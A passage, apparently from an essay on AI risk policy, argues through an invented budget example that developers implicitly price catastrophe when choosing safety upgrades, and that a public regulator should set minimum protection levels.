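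A team with a fixed budget of 5 units buys the filter and access control, but no single price V fits that choice. Buying access control instead of saving 2 units implies a V above 2,632, while declining to spend 3 more units to replace it with supplier screening implies a V below 1,481. The team isn't being inconsistent, because it had no more money to spend. The implied price should be attributed to whoever set the budget at 5 and could have set it at 8.

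If the price of a catastrophe were infinite, any upgrade that lowered its probability would be worth any expense or loss of usefulness. The cheapest way for a developer to eliminate the risk from its own system would be not to release it. Some opponents of pricing would accept that conclusion for the most dangerous systems, and their position is consistent. A developer that releases its system can't hold that position, because it has already accepted some probability of catastrophe in exchange for something else.

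The argument still supports caution about who sets the price and how. Victims of a catastrophe have no part in the developer's calculation, and estimates of V for events that have never happened may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the invented example, an error of that size is enough to change the best choice from access control to all three upgrades. These are good reasons for a public body to set a minimum level of protection, as the American nuclear regulator does, and to ignore cost when setting it.
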